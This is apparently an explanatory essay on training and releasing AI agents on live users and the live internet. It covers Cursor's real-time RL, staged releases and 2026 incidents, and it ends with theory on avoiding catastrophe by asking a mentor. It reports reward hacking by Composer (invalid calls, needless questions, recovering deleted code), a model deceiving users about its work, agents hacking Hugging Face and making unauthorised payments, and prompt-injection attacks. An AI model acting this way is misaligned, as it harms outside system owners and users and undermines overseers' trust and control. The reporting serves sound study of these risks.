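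Permits are one substitute for individual consent, because they let public officials decide on everyone's behalf. In California, though, state agencies make most of these decisions. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that, after the freeway order and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials called for more control over where driverless cars operate. The 2026 rules do let local emergency officials declare a temporary exclusion zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. CBT News' *Waymo launching driverless rides in four new cities* mentions a string of recalls and a warning from NHTSA, the federal regulator, about interference with first responders.

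The main reply to the consent objection is that delaying driverless cars also causes deaths. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, and about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, modelled releasing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than average human drivers, compared with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In most scenarios, the earlier release saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

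Waymo's 55 avoided serious crashes amount to about one for every 5 million miles. If the benchmark is right, a city that delayed a service that would have driven 50 million miles in a year would have about ten more serious crashes. Bystanders would also benefit from the service, since Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists.

But the reply justifies only a system that is already safer than the driving it replaces. It doesn't justify Uber's car in 2018, and Waymo's record can't establish that a Cybercab is safe. The reply is also weakest early on, when a company has driven too few miles to know whether its cars will prevent more deaths than they cause. At that stage, a company that tests with alert specialists, on few streets and at low speeds, imposes much less risk on people who never agreed to it than one that relies on its customers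 to keep watch.

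## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on users' reactions

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Composer, that can read and change a project's files and run commands. In March 2026 its developer was retraining Composer on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is also trained in simulated projects, where, as in RLHF, nobody relies on its work, but its live training takes place in customers' own code.

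SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). The editor became Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Most public information about the method comes from Cursor's own staff and predates both changes.

### The user is harder to simulate than the computer

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulated training, in which each attempt at a task runs on its own virtual machine with the same tools as the real editor and controlled internet access. A virtual machine behaves very much like a customer's computer, so coding agents' performance drops less than robots' does when they move from simulation to real use.

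In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the person giving the instructions. Real requests are short and leave a lot out. The median description of tasks from Cursor's own engineers was 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public coding benchmarks, even though the engineers' tasks required far more code. Developers could train a second model to simulate the user, but Composer would then learn to satisfy that model even where it gets users wrong.

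In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks that earn reward in the fake one.

Live training can't produce a coding agent from scratch, though. In simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows fairly precisely what worked, but a customer's request produces only one attempt. Customers also stop using a bad model, which leaves no reactions to learn from. Cassano's team therefore teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulation, and starts live training only when the model is good enough to ship.

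### The first version: autocomplete

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or ignores it. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor plenty of reactions to train on. The model also had to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the existing code sometimes doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit.

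In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises its reward will show no suggestion when p is lower. The actual rule also accounted for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

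The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the reduction came almost entirely from suggestions they wouldn't have accepted.

The signal is fairly crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an imitation of the Tab loop, built outside Cursor, that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. If the user stops to answer the phone, the model is trained as though the suggestion was bad.

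### Five hours from reaction to new version

Composer's cycle runs as follows.

1. Customers use the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, in their own projects.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Software turns signs that customers were happy or unhappy with the model's work into rewards.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more likely.
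5. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to customers who use Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them.

The tests in step 5 are the last check before customers receive an update, but such tests can be misleading. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data for that later model accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. A similar mistake in the live loop could let a worse checkpoint pass.

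### What goes wrong with old data

Speed matters because the training method assumes that the data come from the model it is updating. Suppose users accept suggestion A 75 per cent of the time and suggestion B 65 per cent. Under the simplified Tab rule, the average reward is then 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. If the current model shows each one 50 times in 100 requests, the total reward is 50 × 0.5 = 25 for A and 50 × 0.4 = 20 for B, so the update favours A.

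Now suppose the data come from an older checkpoint that showed A 10 times and B 90 times. A's total is then 5 and B's is 36. In the plain version of the method, the update favours B, the worse suggestion, only because the old model showed it more often.

Developers can correct for this by weighting each reaction by the current model's probability of the action divided by the old model's. Here the weights are 5 for A and 0.56 for B, which restores the totals of 25 and 20. But A's total then depends on only ten reactions, each counted five times. A coding agent's work can run to thousands of tokens, and the weights can become far more extreme when the software multiplies together the ratios for all the tokens.

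Training on old data can also keep correcting a problem after it has gone. If an earlier checkpoint edited too eagerly, its records will continue to penalise edits even though the current checkpoint no longer overedits, and the agent may end up hardly editing at all. Jackson and colleagues cite such overshooting as a reason to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO performed well despite some staleness. Cursor allows some in simulated training, because waiting for every attempt to finish would leave expensive processors idle. Cassano says Cursor accepts the idle time instead in the live loop.

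### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The results don't include starting levels, the number of users or margins of error. If the change is relative and customers had been keeping 80 per cent of edits, they would now keep about 82 per cent.

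None of these measures shows whether the code was correct. An edit may stay because it works or because nobody read it, and a security flaw may not surface for months. A customer who gives up without complaining never sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The share of edits that stay also rises if the agent stops attempting difficult edits. Since part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, the test probably measures something close to what the training optimised. A count of bugs six months later would be stronger evidence.

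### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Cursor designed Tab's reward so that the model could avoid a penalty by showing no suggestion. Composer's reward rules also made it possible to avoid penalties in similar ways that nobody had intended, and the model learned two of them during training.

Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward values, so suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task where the agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, an attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average.

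Composer works by calling tools, such as one that reads a file, and it sometimes writes an invalid call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Discarding an example has much the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, which is better than the −0.4 expected from a genuine attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success. Composer could therefore avoid the penalty on tasks it was likely to fail by writing an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call now earns −1, a genuine attempt is the better choice even with a 30 per cent chance of success.

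Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because bad edits lowered its reward but there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward rule, this incentive never reversed. Left alone, the incentive would have made the agent's rate of editing fall steeply.

Treating every question as a failure would have been a poor fix, because a vague request often calls for a clarifying question. In the example, with a penalty of 0.1 per question, the agent would ask whenever its chance of success was below 45 per cent. With a penalty of 0.6, it would ask only below 20 per cent, and would otherwise change the customer's code on a guess. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, but hasn't published the new rule. Its tests for Composer 2 cover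 both kinds of error, with some ambiguous requests and some user questions that call for no edit.

### Do live users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions and turns them into rewards. They argue that it is also harder to get away with, because customers with work to do will object to cheating that a simulator would reward with a higher score. Those objections alert Cursor to the flaw the model exploited.

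Their two cases give this argument only weak support. They say they caught the needless questions through monitoring rather than complaints, and they don't explain how they found the broken calls. Customers presumably disliked both, but the reward rule gave that dislike too little weight, so the behaviour spread.

Developers catch cheating in simulators too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which software removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out how the deleted function had been declared. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of an outside library. Cursor found both problems with automated monitoring tools. Its developers also noticed Composer 2 leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments while they were training it in simulation.

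Live training avoids some of these tricks, because a real request seldom comes with a deleted answer that the agent could recover. Customers will also notice irritating habits that simulated scores don't measure. But they are less likely to notice cheating that makes the work look good. If an agent hides an error message instead of fixing the error, the program appears to run and the customer may keep the edit. A well-designed hidden test in a simulator could catch this immediately. Cursor's argument is therefore plausible for behaviour that annoys people but doubtful for behaviour that misleads them. A fair test would be to plant the same flaw in both kinds of training and measure how long developers take to find it.

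A simulator could probably have revealed the broken calls without exposing any customers to them, because the fault was in a bookkeeping rule that works the same way without a human. The needless questions are a better reason to use live data, since how bad they are depends on how real people feel about being asked.

### Who pays for a bad checkpoint

Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, points out in the Sequoia Capital interview that in live training, the customer gets the bad result. That customer may lose hours to a bug.

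Programmers have unusually good protection against such errors. They can read the agent's changes, test them and undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, so they can recover from most bad edits. But undoing an edit doesn't restore a database that the agent deleted by running a command. A faulty change that the programmer accepts without reading can also affect people who use the finished software. In September 2026 the company released a further safeguard, a bot called Rollouts. Lalkaka writes in *Bots for the last mile* that it follows a change until it is in live use, flags anything that gets worse and acts to restore a healthy state.

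Customers can refuse to supply training data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on their code, prompts and editor actions only if Privacy Mode is off. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says that individuals have to turn it on themselves, while for teams it is on by default and administrators can enforce it. The permission also covers training outside the live loop. Grok 4.5, for example, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents.

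Privacy Mode governs the use of data, and Cursor doesn't describe it as a way to avoid new checkpoints, although customers can choose a different model. Privacy Mode may also skew what Composer learns, because if most teams leave it on, the reactions come mainly from individuals, whose projects may differ from those of large companies. People who only use software built with Cursor have no setting to change.

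### Longer tasks bring fewer reactions

In March 2026 most interactions were short, and Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A customer who gives the agent four-hour tasks might react only twice in a working day. Jackson and colleagues expect these rarer reactions to be clearer, because the customer will be judging a finished result. But a single reaction to hundreds of tool calls doesn't show which of them caused a problem.

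To address part of this problem when training Composer 2.5, Cursor added a hint at the point where the model went wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools. The model with the hint served as the teacher, and on-policy distillation moved the model without the hint towards the teacher's choices at that step. This works only if something can locate the mistake, which is easy for a missing tool but hard for a poor design decision made three hours earlier.

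Longer tasks also conflict with the five-hour cycle. If a task takes six hours, Cursor may replace the checkpoint that started it before the customer sees the result, so the customer's reaction is stale data by the time it arrives. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle again as tasks grow, which would keep the data on-policy but leave customers working with any faulty checkpoint for longer.

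## AI agents released in stages and trained with internet access

If a checkpoint is faulty, all customers who use Cursor's Auto setting receive it at about the same time. A staged release would let the developer find and repair the fault while few people were exposed to it. The usual argument for staging is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a system will fail. Writing for OpenAI, Sheahan (2026) similarly argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model receives the full range of requests people make. Sheahan's method uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose failures from users' responses.

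A small first stage limits the harm, but it also makes rare failures harder for developers to find. Suppose 1,000 users each give an agent ten tasks a day. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks will appear about every ten days. One that happens once in 10 million tasks will take nearly three years to appear on average, but with 10 million users it would happen ten times a day.

### From GPT-2 to agents that act

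In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text it received, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published two more versions in May and August, and the largest in November after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. What OpenAI learned between stages informed its release decisions and its work on detecting machine-written text. It didn't affect GPT-2's training, which OpenAI had finished for all four versions before the first stage. OpenAI also couldn't return to an earlier stage, because it had no way to recall models that people had downloaded.

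OpenAI kept GPT-3 (2020) on its own computers so it could watch for misuse and cut off customers. It had worried mainly about political influence campaigns, but in *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) it reported that the misuse it saw included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI also used customers' prompts to train InstructGPT, an early model that used RLHF, by paying workers to write and rank answers to them.

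Unexpected behavior can do more harm when AI agents browse, buy and send messages than when a model writes a bad paragraph, which the reader can ignore. An email, for example, can't be taken back once a customer has read it. OpenAI released its browsing agent Operator in January 2025 only to US subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, and it required users to take control to enter passwords and payment details.

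### A thousand people try Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers a browser extension that could read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, focused on *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In one internal test, the agent read an email with instructions to delete messages, supposedly for security reasons, and deleted them without checking with the user.

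Anthropic blocked the extension from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content. Users decided which other sites it could enter, and it had to ask before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. In an experimental autonomous mode, it asked less often but kept some protections for the most sensitive actions.

Before the pilot, Anthropic measured how often attacks succeeded.

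| Test | Without the new safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Four types of attack specific to browsers | 35.7% | 0% |

The 11.2 per cent figure is for autonomous mode. At that rate, an agent that met six such attacks would have a 51 per cent chance of falling for at least one, assuming the attacks were independent. The zero is only limited reassurance, because it covers just four types of attack that Anthropic already knew about.

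Anthropic wanted to learn from the pilot what its own tests couldn't show about the requests people make, the sites they visit and the attacks they encounter there. It planned to use examples of unsafe behaviour to train both the model and its *classifiers*, separate programs that look for suspicious instructions. It also planned to use what it learned about people's preferences to design better permission controls, which doesn't require retraining the model.

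Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November and to its other paying customers in December. By then it had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against which a simulated attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic still called that a meaningful risk. It credited the improvement to better classifiers, attacks by human experts and training on prompt injections in simulated web pages, but did not say how many failures pilot users had found. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the pilot added to the training data. Simulated pages, which put no one's mailbox at risk, seem to have supplied at least a large part of it.

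### Users grant more autonomy as they gain experience

Permission controls protect people only while they are switched on. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), McCain, Millar and colleagues at Anthropic studied records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

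However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.) Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and intervening, much like the supervisors in HG-DAgger. The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

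The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns also grew longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was fairly smooth across new model releases, so McCain and colleagues doubt that better models alone explain it. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

The higher rate of interruptions is some evidence against the worry that familiarity makes people inattentive. But the study couldn't count the errors that users should have caught but didn't. People who have run 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so part of the difference may come from which users stayed.

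McCain and colleagues also examined individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. They classified 0.8 per cent of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. They used the records to measure risk and to recommend better monitoring after release, but did not use them to retrain any models.

### Dots spread in nine weeks

OpenAI launched *Dots*, always-on agents that work across the accounts their users connect, on 29 September 2026. It first offered them to paying ChatGPT users, but chief executive Sam Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to customers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as it announced in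 *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Dots are on by default on the Enterprise plan.

Users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). In one example, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices, but requests a refund only after the owner approves.

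OpenAI was also selective about which model Dots run on, choosing GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that Dots appeared less than a day after the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Among other problems, GPT-6.1 Astra regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Such deception would be especially damaging in a staged release, because users often learn of an agent's mistakes from its own reports.

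The controls OpenAI describes are safeguards. If an owner refuses a refund request, OpenAI could turn the refusal into a rule for that owner's dot, which changes no model, or into a training example, as Cursor does with customers' reactions. Under its long-standing ChatGPT policy, OpenAI trains on individuals' conversations unless they opt out and excludes business customers' data by default. If the same policy covers Dots, a Plus subscriber's refusal could help retrain the model, while a company's refusal would normally affect only that company's settings.

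### Training and testing on other people's websites

Owners of Dots choose which accounts to connect. In 2026 OpenAI also let some agents use the live internet during training and evaluation, and the owners of the websites they visited had no say. Other agents reached the internet when they should not have been able to.

In the most serious case, which became public in July, two OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services.

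OpenAI then began an extensive review of its agents' internet use. Most of the activity it had examined by late September was routine research, in which agents read public pages to answer questions, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Agents often used government sites because they treated them as authoritative. But some agents went beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere online.

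Transluce, an outside research lab, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. The department found no sign that this affected its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at several states' websites, but it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six initial reports. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't provided. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI's investigation, training may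 have reinforced some of the unwanted behaviour.

OpenAI used these findings mostly to set safeguards, including stronger security, wider monitoring and an end to live internet access in training and evaluation. It also used them to improve the automated grading that helps determine which behaviour is rewarded in later training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company is giving models more training on behaviour that could harm outside systems.

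### Months before anyone noticed

Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It did not find the 26 June wallet payment until September. There had been earlier warnings in the case of the Hugging Face breach. About a month before an alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission. After the alert, on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

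Gaps in monitoring probably explain part of the delay. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools.

Developers also can't count on the victims to notice. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. None of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI now notifies organisations when it finds that their systems may have been affected. NPR reports that such a notice doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident, and may only concern a weakness worth fixing.

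These delays also matter for staged releases, because a stage gives little protection if it ends before anyone learns what went wrong in it. At least 67 days passed between the wallet payment and its discovery, while the December expansion of Dots came 64 days after launch. If a dot had made a similar payment on its first day and OpenAI had taken as long to find it, the agents would have reached many more people before the discovery.

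The comparison is a little unfair to Dots, since an owner who sees a strange payment will probably complain, and OpenAI's monitoring has improved. In August the company said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something worrying. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

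The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, so OpenAI found and published it within ten days. This is encouraging, but the list alone can't show that detection has become faster. It leaves out any October failures that OpenAI hasn't found yet, and those are the ones with the longest delays.

### Two pauses and the conditions for resuming

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations then continued, but on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to use the smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before it went ahead with the largest one.

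The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's two conditions for resuming: it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

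OpenAI also decided not to train the model involved any further, even though the reward had correctly penalised its behaviour. It evidently wasn't willing to rely on the penalty to correct the error.

Training resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days, but that seems to be counted from the incident itself. Condon reports that OpenAI decided on the wider halt on 25 September, which would make it about six days long. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

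Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer. By the end of August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed some work and given some models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped.

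OpenAI made these pauses voluntarily, set its own conditions for ending them, and judged for itself when it had met them. California's regulator, by contrast, could send Cruise back to testing with safety drivers without the company's agreement. Transluce's findings show the value of an outside check, although it had to work partly from traces that agents had left on the open web.

### Would a copy of the web have been enough?

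In October OpenAI announced that it had moved all training of its most advanced models to a stored copy of the web and would keep it there until better safeguards exist. Constantin reports that Anthropic had cut live internet access for its internal evaluations on 9 October. OpenAI can't yet isolate its systems completely, because tests still need some outside connections to run and staff need them to monitor the tests. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws in the new setup that the company doesn't know about.

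Stored copies of websites would probably have worked almost as well for most of the activity in OpenAI's review. An agent learning to answer a question from census tables, for example, doesn't need the live Census Bureau site. Copies go out of date, but developers can update them without having an unreliable agent fetch the pages.

A copy is much less useful for learning to act. A stored shop page can't run out of stock while the agent is ordering, and a stored inbox can't receive a reply to the agent's last email. Driving simulators in which other cars repeat their recorded movements have the same weakness. Developers can build artificial shops and inboxes that respond, but they have to predict how real ones would behave.

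Artificial environments also have faults. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned them to training only after repairing them. It now also asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they begin an evaluation, because agents that can't complete a task often look for ways around it.

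A simulation can expose serious misbehaviour without involving outsiders. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to behave badly and tested it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI model generating the response to each action. The model attacked simulated companies. None of the publicly available Claude models Anthropic tested in the same scenarios behaved as badly. But Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems in the July incidents, so behaving fairly well in simulation doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside it.

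The July incidents also suggest one reason the results might differ. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, when they did. Anthropic suspects that the models explained away evidence that the systems they found were real. A fully simulated test can't show whether a model would recognize a real system and stop.

This is the best argument for some use of real environments, but it justifies much less than general internet access during training. Like pedestrians who share a street with a driverless car, the outsiders in these cases had not consented. They also had less to gain, because pedestrians may benefit if driverless cars crash less often, while a statistics agency gets almost nothing from an agent that practises on its website, except perhaps a warning about a weakness.

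Consent is also easier to obtain online. A carmaker can't ask everyone who might cross the road, but an AI developer can identify the owners of a few hundred websites, ask them to take part and pay them for it. The agent could then make its mistakes on real systems whose owners know about the trial and have backups. Such a trial would cover far fewer situations than the open web, but the owners would be watching for failures as well as the developer, and the developer would know whom to contact when it found one.

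## Learning when one mistake cannot be undone

Learning by trial and error is poorly suited to tasks where a mistake cannot be undone, because the learner may have to make the mistake to discover that it is one. If an agent deletes files from a website, the owner can restore them from a backup if there is one, but nothing a surgical robot learns after killing a patient makes up for the death.

### Small risks multiply

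A system that runs a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster in each round of a task has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 rounds without one, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, it would need a risk per round of about 1 in 100,000.

Most guarantees for learning by trial don't rule out an irreversible mistake. They usually limit *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of a good policy, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But if the average risk of disaster per round falls from 1 per cent over 100 rounds to 0.1 per cent over 10,000, the chance of avoiding disaster throughout also falls, from 37 per cent to 0.005 per cent.

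Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much damage, so an algorithm can try everything and keep what works. Some theorists cap the loss from any one action. Others assume that the learner returns to the start after each attempt, or that it can always get from any situation to any other. Still others judge the learner only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, a learner that has wrecked its car gets a perfect score afterward, because no policy could do better from there.

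Simply dropping the assumption makes the problem hopeless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which without trying one, so it needs information from another source.

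### A mentor who answers questions

In the 2024 model, a mentor provides that information. In each round the learner observes a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, whose action then takes effect. The round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened already.

The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. With payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.98, the product is about 0.97. If the mentor's chance over the same three rounds would have been 0.99, the learner's regret is 0.02. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

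Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The usual requirement, that the average regret approach zero, is much weaker.

In general, if an algorithm asks its mentor for help at a rate that approaches zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into sections and sets the right action in each one independently, so the algorithm learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answers about the others.

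With 10,000 equally common sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. In a typical version of the construction, each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, which cuts its chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly 1 in 77,000.

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy is learnable in the ordinary sense, meaning that the learner knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is not too flexible. For choices between two actions, one measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", one for each value of c, have a VC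 dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. The independent sections in the negative result allow any combination of actions, so their VC dimension grows without limit.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm brings the regret and the rate of asking towards zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly. The condition about clustering is unnecessary if a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, is finite. With a mentor and one further assumption about similar situations, avoiding catastrophe is then no harder than ordinary learning where catastrophes can't happen.

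### How the learner decides when to ask

The algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. In a few rounds chosen at random, ask the mentor and lower the weight of each policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see what action it proposes.
4. Search the stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is close enough, take the action. Otherwise ask the mentor and store the answer.

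The first three steps limit the number of mistakes, and the last limits the harm from each one. That step relies on *local generalisation*, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Copying the mentor's action from another situation adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.01 and the learner copies only from situations within a distance of 0.02, each mistake adds at most 0.0002 to the risk, so 50 mistakes add at most 1 per cent. DAgger's parameter u also limits the harm from a mistake, but only if an expert takes over afterwards.

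The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped sharply at 3 mm, a distance measure that treated the two spots as close would mislead the learner. The learner needs a sound way to measure distance, but it doesn't need to know L.

### When actions change what comes next

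The 2024 model scores the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it leaves out compounding error. The 2025 extension compares separate runs from the same starting point, with no resets, and requires the learner to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. If the mentor reaches a permanently good state ("Heaven") and the learner a permanently bad one ("Hell"), the difference counts against the learner in every later round.

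The proof splits the regret into the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in those situations. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the regret in an additive version of the catastrophe model. Since that regret approaches zero, the average loss of reward per round does too. The algorithm needs no changes for this step and still asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

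The share can shrink very slowly. Ignoring constants, it falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. After a million rounds, the learner would be asking about 3 per cent of the time with one dimension and 53 per cent with ten. With ten dimensions, getting down to 10 per cent would take 10^22 rounds. The authors expect that starting with a set of recordings would help considerably, because the learner would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

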